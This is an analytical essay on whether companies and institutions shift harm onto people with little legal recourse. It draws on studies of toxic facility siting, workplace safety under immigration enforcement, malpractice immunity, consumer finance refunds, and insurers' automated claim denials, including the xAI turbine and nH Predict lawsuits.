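Studies that compare areas by zip code or by circles around facilities can't show who arrived first if their data cover only one point in time. The law review article *Environmental Justice and Toxic Releases* criticized early siting evidence because it often didn't establish whether the facility or the minority population came first. Answering that question requires the facilities' opening dates and several decades of census data.

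Vicki Been and Francis Gupta studied facilities that opened nationwide between 1970 and 1990 in *Coming to the Nuisance or Going to the Barrios?* (1997). They found that companies had put them in disproportionately Hispanic areas, but they found no substantial evidence that companies had favored Black areas, and poorer areas were less likely to get one. These results only partly support the idea that companies pick vulnerable places. They also found little sign that a facility's opening changed a neighborhood's makeup much, which leaves almost no support for the idea that vulnerable people move in later.

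In *Which Came First?* (2001), Manuel Pastor, Jim Sadd and John Hipp studied Los Angeles County over three decades and concluded that where companies put facilities mattered more than minorities moving in afterwards. They also found that plants tended to arrive in neighborhoods undergoing racial transition. These neighborhoods may be easier to build in because their residents don't know one another yet, which fits Hamilton's account better than the cheap-land explanation. In 2015 Mohai and Saha returned to the national question, using their circles and facility opening dates from the mid-1960s to the mid-1990s. They found that minority neighborhoods were already disproportionately likely to receive facilities, and that the population changes people had blamed on the plants had usually begun before the plants opened.

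The evidence on hazardous waste therefore suggests that siting explains unequal exposure better than later move-in does. It is much less certain how much weak opposition affects siting. Land and transport surely explain why these plants cluster in industrial districts. Residents' willingness to pay for clean air is hard to separate from their ability to organize, since both tend to rise with income. Spencer Banzhaf, Lala Ma and Christopher Timmins, who reviewed the research for economists in *Environmental Justice* (2019), regarded unequal exposure as established. They considered four causes: companies' siting decisions, households moving toward pollution, bargaining between the two, and discriminatory politics or enforcement. They concluded that nobody yet knew how much weight to give each one.

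The remedy depends on the cause. If companies avoid people who can fight a plant, giving everyone else a lawyer would change where plants go. If poorer families move near plants because housing there is cheap, a lawyer would help them win compensation, but rents would stay low and keep attracting other poor families.

### Clean air on the days that count

Once a plant is running, its costs depend partly on what regulators measure. In the United States, many monitors for airborne particles run only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air was significantly dirtier on the other five days. Weekly patterns of activity can't explain the difference, because a six-day schedule falls on a different day of the week each time.

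Zou found that the gap came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts. The cuts improved the readings used to enforce the standard, which are a proxy for the air people breathe all week.

This is strong evidence that harm can shift to wherever nobody records it, but not that it shifts between groups, because the same residents breathe the air on all six days. For that, the gaps in measurement would have to fall on some neighborhoods more than others. Corbett Grainger and Andrew Schreiber examined this possibility in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?* (2019). Local regulators have considerable influence over where monitors go, and a bad reading can force their area to adopt expensive controls,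 so they have a reason to avoid placing monitors in the dirtiest spots. Residents of a place with no monitor would then have trouble even noticing the harm, which is the first step of recourse. A regulator could close the gap Zou found by measuring on randomly chosen days, but that wouldn't help people who live far from any monitor.

### The gas turbines in Southaven

AI companies have recently become polluters themselves. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX, runs large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It installed gas turbines to power the second, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in federal court in April 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines without an air permit between August and December 2025, and that together the turbines could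 emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Earthjustice.

In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that it didn't need a permit for the turbines, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. A permit would have required xAI to install the best available pollution controls. The plaintiffs reply that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

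On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she held the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but said its view did not bind the court. Eleven days earlier, she had let the US Justice Department join the case but not end it, which the department had sought to do partly on national security grounds (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). Neither ruling is a final judgment on what xAI owes.

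The local demographics don't establish that xAI chose the site because residents were less able to fight back. By the NAACP complaint's figures, Southaven is about 39% Black and neighboring Horn Lake more than 50%, both far above the national share. But Southaven's share is close to Mississippi's as a whole, and a fair test would compare the area with the other sites xAI could have used, which the complaint doesn't do. xAI may also have chosen the location because a power plant is most useful near the facility it powers, and a single satellite photograph in the complaint shows both.

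The neighbors have also resisted. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood of Memphis less than ten miles from the Southaven plant, had already fought the turbines at xAI's first data center. A company looking only for weak opposition would not obviously choose to build so close to people who had just organized against it. xAI might have preferred Mississippi's regulator to the one in Memphis, but the court documents don't establish that. People near the Southaven plant have since brought a proposed class action of their own over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

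The case is better evidence about how much causing harm costs a company than about whether companies choose victims with little recourse. The maximum civil penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasts a year. A company racing to build AI might well pay that to avoid waiting for a permit, although xAI's defense is that it relied on what the regulator told it. Legal recourse was also slow. The turbines began arriving in August 2025, and it took 15 months to get a court ruling that they weren't exempt. The EPA had already ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run, but Earthjustice says drone footage showed some in Southaven operating without permits nearly two weeks after the EPA's ruling.

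Taking part in the official process was also hard. In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site. The NAACP (2026) complained that the hearing took place on Election Day, nearly three hours' drive from the people affected. Few people can give up a working day to attend a hearing, so a regulator who judged opposition by attendance would have underestimated it.

### From neighborhoods to individuals

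Smokestack filters protect everyone nearby, so any pollution controls that the NAACP wins will also protect people who have never heard of its suit. But software that decides cases one at a time can give a retired lawyer a careful review and the family next door a quick one, so the family is no longer protected by living near someone who complains.

People harmed by individual automated decisions also lose the chance to compare notes. Everyone near the Southaven turbines can see and hear them, and a permit hearing, however inconvenient, gives residents a date to turn up. Two people wrongly refused by the same program may never learn about each other. Hamilton's measure, voter turnout, would be much less useful here, because a town with high turnout can still be full of people who face an insurer or an employer alone.

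Most of the costs that can outweigh the advantage of weak opposition also disappear. In the developer's calculation, a $5 million difference in land and transport costs was enough to outweigh a large difference in the risk of a fight. A company that sends one applicant's file to a human reviewer and refuses another's outright has no land or transport costs, so even a small difference in the chance of an appeal could determine who gets the review. The company can also change how it handles files within a week, whereas an incinerator stays in place for decades, which gives its neighbors time to organize.

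An investigator with access to a company's program can submit the same file twice, changing only a detail that predicts whether the person will complain, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers who study facility siting have no equivalent test, because nobody can build the same waste plant in two neighborhoods to see which one objects. They have spent decades trying to work out whether the facilities or the residents arrived first.

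## How are people treated when they cannot sue or complain?

Governments sometimes weaken one group's legal recourse while leaving a similar group's unchanged. Economists call this a natural experiment, and it gives researchers a comparison they lack for waste plants. If harm then rises only for the first group, the loss of recourse is a likely cause. The best evidence of this kind comes from American workplaces and hospitals, and the results are mixed.

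### Workers who stopped complaining

In July 2005, immigration agents posing as safety officials called a largely Hispanic group of construction workers at an Air Force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to a mandatory safety meeting and arrested those who were undocumented. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) reports that complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then fell substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but stayed roughly flat at those with few.

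Grittner and Johnson ran a broader test using Secure Communities, a program that checked the fingerprints of everyone the local police arrested against immigration records. The government lacked the scanners and staff to start everywhere at once, so it added counties gradually between 2008 and 2013. Grittner and Johnson could therefore compare outcomes before and after a county joined, between counties that had joined and those that hadn't, and between industries with many Hispanic workers and industries with few. Combining these comparisons would remove the effects of anything that affected a whole industry nationwide in a given year, or Hispanic workers everywhere.

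Grittner and Johnson studied farming, construction and manufacturing, and counted OSHA inspections that followed either a worker's complaint or a serious accident, meaning one that killed a worker or put at least three in the hospital. They estimated that complaints fell by about 18% and serious accidents rose by about 16% in an entirely Hispanic workforce, compared with one that had no Hispanic workers. These figures are extrapolations, because no industry in any county was entirely Hispanic. In the fifth of cases with the highest Hispanic share, which averaged 35%, complaints fell by 9% and serious accidents rose by 4%. When the researchers kept only industries with at least 500 workers in a county, where the workforce data are more reliable, the estimates for an entirely Hispanic workforce grew to a 32% fall in complaints and a 30% rise in serious accidents.

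Accidents rose as complaints fell, so it is implausible that complaints fell because work had become safer. Inspectors also found more safety violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers once the program began. In a later version of the paper, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), Grittner and Johnson concluded that the pattern best fits employers spending less on safety because they expected fewer complaints. Minimum wage violations also rose, according to *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025), a summary by the California advocacy group Worksafe.

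The effects on complaints and accidents disappeared where a union represented the workers. This is consistent with recourse being the cause, because unions can protect members from retaliation and help them complain anonymously. But unions also negotiate over safety directly, and their members may be less likely to be undocumented.

The main weakness of the study is that Secure Communities changed more than workers' willingness to call a regulator. A worker afraid of deportation may also avoid arguing with a supervisor or refusing a dangerous task, so accidents could rise even if the employer never thought about inspections. Grittner and Johnson also had no data on who worked at each site, so they estimated the Hispanic share of each industry from a 1% census sample. The percentages are rough because the average industry in a county had only 0.4 accident inspections a year, and the mathematical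 transformation behind the estimates can be read as a percentage only when counts are much larger.

The study is stronger evidence of a shift in harm toward Hispanic workers than of an absolute increase. Accidents fell by about 5% where there were no Hispanic workers, perhaps because the program eliminated some risky jobs, and that decline accounts for part of the 16% gap. Accidents rose by about 11% where the whole workforce was Hispanic, but this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

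OSHA inspected less than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016, and complaints prompted about a fifth of its inspections over the preceding decade. Other agencies depend far more on complaints, which prompted 78% of inspections by the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division in 2004. The department has ended an agreement that had generally kept immigration enforcement away from active wage investigations since 2011, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Paul DeCamp Quoted in KQED on End of Federal Labor and Immigration*.

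### Patients who could not sue

The US military provides something close to the opposite test. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) covers a period when active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital. Their spouses and children could sue the same hospital, and anyone treated at a civilian hospital could sue too. Comparing soldiers and family members at both kinds of hospital helps separate the effect of immunity from the effects of being a soldier or being treated on a base. Patients might still choose a hospital according to how sick they are, so Frakes and Gruber also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and people had to go elsewhere.

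Doctors' immunity from lawsuits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction seems to have come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. If those tests had been useful, some patients should have done worse without them, so it seems more likely that doctors had ordered many of them to protect themselves in court.

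Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Soldiers are mostly young and fit, so bad outcomes are rare and a small increase would be hard to detect. A missed diagnosis may also cause no visible harm for years. Even so, these patients got less care with no measurable loss of quality, which is strong reason to doubt that people without recourse must get worse care.

Other evidence comes from the many states that cap noneconomic damages for malpractice. These damages compensate for pain and suffering rather than medical bills or lost wages. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. It used Patient Safety Indicators, which are federal measures of adverse events in hospitals, such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient. Patient safety generally got worse after the caps. Injuries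 rose but deaths did not, according to Relias Media, a publisher for health care professionals.

States don't adopt caps at random, so something else may have been changing in those five states. The indicators also depend on what hospitals record. If caps made hospitals less afraid of lawsuits, they might have recorded complications more candidly, which would make patient safety appear to decline even if it hadn't.

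Earlier research found a smaller effect. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* used national hospital and health surveys going back to 1979 and estimated that malpractice liability plays at most a modest role in improving care. A scholar who reviewed Zabinski and Black's work for the legal website Jotwell called the evidence on whether injury law deters negligence "maddeningly inconclusive".

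Zabinski and Black's result concerns patients as a whole, but caps reduce some patients' awards far more than others'. Suppose a state caps noneconomic damages at $250,000, and two patients, a surgeon and a retired cleaner, each suffer an injury that a jury values at $750,000 in pain. The surgeon has also lost $2 million in earnings. The cap cuts the surgeon's award by 18%, from $2.75 million to $2.25 million, and the cleaner's by two-thirds, from $750,000 to $250,000. If hospitals respond to the cost of an injury, a cap should weaken their incentive to protect the cleaner far more than their incentive to protect the surgeon. Testing this would require comparing how injury rates changed for patients with high and low earnings.

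### Who sues after a medical injury

The prediction that harm will shift onto the poor assumes that poor people file claims less often than others who are equally badly hurt. Burstin, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Do the poor sue more?*, tested this with about 31,000 hospital records from New York in 1984. They found 51 patients who had filed malpractice claims and matched each with five who hadn't, pairing injured patients with injured and uninjured with uninjured. The odds that a poor patient had filed were about one-fifth of those for other patients, and for uninsured patients they were about one-tenth. With only 51 claimants, these estimates are very imprecise, and the true odds for poor patients could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 80% of the odds for others. Burstin and colleagues concluded that doctors had little reason to turn away poor patients for fear of lawsuits.

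*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 14,700 records from 1992. Physicians judged that negligence had injured 161 of the patients, only four of whom filed a claim. In Colorado, the researchers compared the injured patients who did not file with 256 people who had filed claims. Those who did not file had 3.6 times the odds of being on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and seven times the odds of being 75 or older. They were also more likely to have a low income, but chance could explain that difference.

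The Colorado comparison mixes two questions, who sues after a negligent injury and who sues at all. Many people who file malpractice claims have not suffered negligence, at least according to reviewing physicians. Of the 18 claims that Studdert and colleagues could match to a hospital record, 14 involved no discernible negligence.

Two other studies cast doubt on the idea that poorer people are less likely to file claims. *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim*, which examined claims over harm to children, found that neither family income nor the mother's education affected the chance of filing. *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice* (Helland and Klerman, 2024) found that poorer parts of New York City produce more claims. It used reports from 2003 to 2013 by lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of the award and must report every case they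 close, including abandoned ones. Each additional $10,000 in a zip code's median household income was associated with about 9% fewer injury claims per resident, and about 7% fewer for malpractice alone. The difference nearly disappeared for awards above $100,000.

But Helland and Klerman counted claims per resident, which doesn't show how often injured people file claims. If a poor neighborhood had twice as many injuries as a rich one and filed one and a half times as many claims, its claims per injury would be a quarter lower. They tried to adjust for this using traffic injuries, and most of their income estimates fell by half or more. They admit that traffic injuries are a poor guide to overall injuries in a city where few people drive. They also had no data on individual incomes, so the claimants in poor areas may have been the better-off residents.

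Their explanation is still persuasive. A lawyer paid out of the award doesn't need a client with money. But these lawyers turn down cases worth too little, so low income better predicts weak recourse when the loss is very small, such as the cost of an $800 scan.

### Refunds in richer and poorer areas

Some people complain as often as others but are less likely to receive compensation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the company concerned, which can explain itself, fix the problem or pay. *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) examines complaints from January 2014 to March 2020, about 5% of which led to a payment. Richer and poorer areas filed nearly equal shares of the complaints, but those from the poorest fifth of areas led to a payment 4.2% of the time,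 compared with 6.3% for the richest fifth.

The gap grew after Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama as president in January 2017 and companies could expect a friendlier regulator.

| Share of complaints that led to a payment | Under Obama | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-income fifth of areas | 6.90% | 5.78% |
| Lowest-income fifth of areas | 5.47% | 3.48% |
| Fifth with the fewest Black residents | 6.41% | 5.54% |
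| Fifth with the most Black residents | 5.77% | 3.04% |

Under Obama, complaints from the areas with the most Black residents were 10% less likely to succeed than those from the areas with the fewest, and under Trump they were 45% less likely. Payments dropped soon after Trump's inauguration, months before the bureau got a new director, so companies seem to have acted on what they expected the regulator to do. Haendler and Heimer suggest that companies kept paying richer customers because those customers bring in more revenue, but they have no direct evidence.

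Much of the overall gap exists because rich and poor people use different financial products and companies. When Haendler and Heimer accounted for either difference, the estimated effect of an area's income or racial makeup fell by roughly two-thirds or more, but did not disappear. The change between administrations is also less clear than the table suggests. The gap began to widen during the 2016 campaign, before anyone knew who would win, and the widening by income was no longer statistically significant when Haendler and Heimer compared complaints against the same company.

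Haendler and Heimer have since changed their explanation. In 2021 they found that complaints from poorer areas were about as long and readable as others, and just as likely to mention a refund. For *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), they obtained confidential data on nearly two million complaints; the successful ones brought an average of $1,470. They found that people with more income and education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and that companies responded to these differences. A company that trained a language model on past payments and used it to handle complaints could reproduce this pattern.

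The 2025 paper also examined what happened when the CFPB checked companies' replies and sent them confidential reports on the deficiencies it found. Payments rose, but the increase went disproportionately to people with more income and education. Stricter oversight can therefore widen the gap if it relies on complaints, because some people write them more effectively than others. The two researchers suggested on a podcast that regulators flag poorly worded but possibly valid complaints for extra review, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025).

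None of this evidence covers people who never filed a complaint. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice* notes that everyone in the CFPB's data already knew the complaint system existed and managed to use it. The equal shares of complaints also don't prove that people in each area were equally likely to complain about a financial problem, because nobody knows how many problems each area had.

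### Why soldiers fared better than construction workers

Losing recourse seems to have hurt Hispanic workers but not soldiers, perhaps because the precautions the workers lost were more useful. A saw guard prevents injuries whether or not anyone sues, but a fourth scan may only help a doctor defend against a lawsuit. Doctors have reason to order such scans if, as Studdert and colleagues found, most malpractice claims follow care that was not negligent. Careful doctors can then still be sued, and extensive test results might help protect them.

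If the company with 40 reviewers assigned all of them to one group, the last reviewer would prevent only about one injury every five years. Removing that reviewer would save a salary, and the added harm would be too small to measure. Going from one reviewer to none, however, would cause about ten more injuries a year. Frakes and Gruber may similarly have observed the loss of the last few precautions in a system that already had plenty, so their result doesn't tell us what would happen if patients lost the first few.

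It also matters whether a hospital can withhold a precaution from one patient. A military doctor can skip a test for a soldier and order it for the soldier's spouse. But the hospital can't easily clean its operating rooms only for people who can sue, so soldiers probably benefited from their families' right to sue. A damage cap applies to every patient in the state, so there are no patients with full recourse to give hospitals a reason to keep shared precautions in place. That could explain why safety fell after caps but not under military immunity, though no study has tested it. Similarly, a saw guard protects everyone who uses the saw, but an employer has less reason to buy one if most of its workers are afraid to complain.

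Soldiers also had other protection, because their doctors still had licenses, colleagues and a professional duty to the patient, and their commanders needed them healthy. A construction worker's employer may face very little pressure apart from complaints. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported a labor federation's estimate that inspectors in California would need more than 200 years to reach every job site at existing staffing levels.

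Automated decisions about individuals often lack the features that seem to have protected soldiers. Careful human review is a useful precaution against software wrongly refusing someone a treatment or benefit, but the operator can withhold it from individual people. A doctor who skips a test may see the patient again the next morning, whereas the software's operator may learn of a mistake only if the person appeals.

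## Who loses when insurance claims are denied and rarely appealed?

Health insurers in several US government programs must report how often they deny prior authorization requests and how often they reverse those denials on appeal. Prior authorization is the insurer's approval that a doctor must get before a patient receives a treatment. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that now cover more than half of the people on Medicare, fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF.

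Insurers therefore reversed only about 9% of all their denials, and roughly 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The four-fifths reversal rate among appealed denials may not hold for the rest, because doctors presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. Appeals can at best help set limits on the true error rate. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer erred, since the first request may have lacked a required document.

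### From a request to a refusal

Automated claims systems differ, but they usually sort requests before anyone decides them. Software first checks whether the plan covers the item and whether the item needs review at all. It then flags requests that look unusual, expensive or fraudulent. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners suing the insurer State Farm, allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) that software then divides homeowners' claims into "no touch" and "low touch" claims, which the company pays almost immediately, and "high touch" claims, which employees investigate.

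The software may also estimate what a claim requires, such as the cost of a new roof or the number of days in a nursing home. A low estimate works as a partial denial. KFF gives the example of an insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. About 27% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 were partial. A patient who gets 10 of 14 sessions has less reason to appeal than one who gets none.

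People can also lose a lot before the insurer makes a decision they could appeal. A homeowner whose claim goes to investigators may wait months with a leaking roof, and the overturn rate doesn't measure this delay.

The results of each round can then become training data for the next. Huskey and Wynn quote a warning that the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, gave insurance regulators: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." If software sends more of one group's claims to investigators, they will find more fraud in that group, and the records will seem to justify the extra suspicion.

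### The price of a wrong denial

Medicare pays Medicare Advantage insurers mostly a fixed amount per member, so an insurer keeps what it doesn't spend on care. Its expected gain from wrongly refusing a request is roughly:

expected gain = S × (1 − a × v) − a × k

S is the cost of the care, a is the chance that the patient appeals, v is the chance that the appeal succeeds, and k is what the insurer loses from an appeal in staff time, penalties and reputation. If the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer saves S. If the patient appeals and wins, the insurer pays S, which it owed anyway, and also loses k.

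KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes two 2026 reports by the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services with figures on care after a hospital stay. The last two columns below add the share of all denials that insurers eventually reversed (the product of the two columns before it) and the average price of a stay in traditional Medicare in 2023.

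| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | $43,000 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | $24,000 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | $16,000 |

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $16,000 nursing stay, and the patient is as likely to appeal and win as the average patient in the last row. The insurer can expect to save about $13,300, minus 18% of whatever an appeal costs it. An appeal would have to cost the insurer about $74,000 to cancel out that saving. This somewhat overstates the saving, because the patient may need extra hospital days or home nursing that the insurer has to cover. But the saving would have to be much smaller for an 18% appeal rate to give the insurer a financial reason to avoid wrong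 denials.

The 95% success rate for nursing stay appeals may mean that insurers are refusing care patients plainly need, or that they give in to almost anyone who appeals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public star rating. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse the denial before that happens. If so, whether a patient gets nursing care depends less on medical need than on whether someone files an appeal.

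Most appeals over denied care in long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals fail, so the high denial rates there don't prove widespread error. A cheaper setting may have been good enough for many of these patients, though insurers may also defend a $43,000 denial harder than a $16,000 one. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions at once, and rehabilitation hospitals treat people recovering from strokes and brain injuries. Yet these patients' denials are appealed about three times as often as Medicare Advantage denials in general, perhaps because a hospital that wants to discharge a patient has its own reason to fight. Very sick people can still have recourse if an institution with staff and a financial interest is on their side.

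Winning an appeal doesn't undo all the harm. The initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average, and many Medicare Advantage members owe a daily charge while they wait in the hospital.

### Why 67% is not a fall from 81%

Since March 2026, insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own coverage, have had to post prior authorization figures on their websites. For *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF collected the 2025 figures from the largest insurers in each program. The marketplace data cover only states that use the federal marketplace.

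| Program | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appeals of standard denials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The 67% and the previous year's 80.7% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the success rate fell sharply. The 80.7% covers urgent and standard requests at all Medicare Advantage insurers, while the 67% covers only standard requests at six large insurers. KFF also weighted the 67% by each insurer's enrollment, whereas the 80.7% is the share of all appeals that succeeded.

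The weighting alone can make a large difference. If one insurer grants 90% of 9,000 appeals and another with equal enrollment grants 40% of 1,000, together they grant 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by enrollment is 65%. Real insurers' appeal rates can differ by an even larger factor. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS and 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group.

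Denial rates can also mislead, because insurers differ in how often they require approval. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance required approval far more often, with 3.0 requests per member against UnitedHealth's 1.0. Each issued about 13 denials for every 100 members, as did Humana. Centene issued about 36, and it reversed 95.5% of the denials that anyone appealed.

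None of these figures separate decisions shaped by software from decisions made by people alone. KFF thinks automation partly explains why the typical standard request now gets an answer within about a day. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Most people with insurance through work are in plans where the employer pays medical bills directly, and those employers don't have to publish any of this.

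### Denials by income and race

Insurers don't have to break down their published figures by patients' income or race, so readers can't tell from them whether poor and rich patients get different answers to the same request. Comparing Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, with other programs is a rough substitute.

This comparison gives little support to the prediction that insurers deny poor people's requests most often. The large Medicaid insurers denied slightly more standard requests than the Medicare Advantage insurers but fewer than the marketplace insurers. UnitedHealth, which operates in all three programs, denied 11% in Medicaid, 17% in Medicare Advantage and 21% in the marketplaces. The programs cover people of different ages with different illnesses, so these rates don't establish that UnitedHealth treats its poorest members best.

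Unlike Medicare Advantage patients, Medicaid and marketplace patients have no automatic outside review when an insurer upholds its own denial. The Inspector General has suggested that the prospect of such a review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine first appeals more closely, which could help explain why those appeals succeed more often than Medicaid appeals. If so, a Medicaid patient with an equally good case is less likely to win, and a wrong denial costs the insurer less. But Medicaid insurers may also make fewer mistakes or face weaker appeals. Reversal rates also vary more among Medicaid insurers than between the two programs. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of the Medicaid denials that people appealed, while CVS reversed 22%.

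A proper test would compare patients who asked the same insurer for the same treatment and record their income, their race and whether anyone appealed. CMS is collecting figures for each plan and type of service in a pilot this year and expects to require them from 2027. KFF expects the data to take several years to become available. Those figures would show only which services and plans have the most denials, unless CMS linked them to patient information.

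### The nH Predict lawsuit

Families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool made by its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' judgment and led the company to wrongly deny care after hospital stays, according to Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need. Optum told Becker's that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the suit "has no merit" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

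No court has decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of the families' claims but let their contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly over whether the company broke that promise, and it could win or lose regardless of how accurate nH Predict or its doctors were.

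The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the families documents about the tool's purpose, the savings the company expected from it, and the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommend care. These could reveal whether managers rewarded employees for shorter stays. The company does not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules, which would be the most direct evidence of what the software responds to.

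The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed, but bringing in a new contractor changes much more than a company's software. UnitedHealth also gave the court evidence that it does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, and the families had no evidence to the contrary. The tool therefore can't explain the 54% and 65% denial rates that the Inspector General found there.

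The case is still far from a trial. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until September 14, 2026 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that regulators have approved.

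That defense matters because of how the families want to measure damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), their lawyers argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they had been promised. Damages calculated this way would not depend on who appealed a denial, so UnitedHealth would have to pay for members who had cost it nothing by not appealing. But the court would first have to let the families represent those members, and that question remains open.

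### The State Farm survey

Huskey and Wynn's lawsuit has direct evidence about race, which the health insurers' figures lack, but much less evidence about software. Wynn and a white neighbor lived in attached townhomes, had State Farm policies, and filed claims after the same storm in March 2022. Wynn says her claim took about three months longer than her neighbor's, required dozens more conversations, and ended with less coverage.

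The complaint also relies on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states. State Farm asked 64% of Black respondents for extra paperwork, compared with 46% of white respondents. It paid 30% of Black respondents within a month, compared with 39% of white respondents. Among Black respondents, 58% needed at least three interactions with employees, compared with 49% of white respondents, though that gap was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the complaint's own analysis.

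The paperwork gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But differences in the type of damage, the age of the house or the size of the claim might explain some of it, and the complaint does not say whether the pollsters adjusted for these. State Farm raised this objection and also criticized the survey's answer categories. The complaint's categories for the number of interactions do overlap, since "one-to-three" and "three or more" both include three. The survey measured delay and effort more than refusal. Huskey and Wynn suggest that the extra burden makes some Black policyholders give up, which would be the most relevant harm here, but they do not say how many.

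In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed two of the homeowners' three claims under the Fair Housing Act and let the third proceed on a theory of disparate impact. Her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) found it plausible that State Farm's software had caused the disparities. At that stage she had to assume that the homeowners' factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether State Farm had discriminated or whether the software worked as they described.

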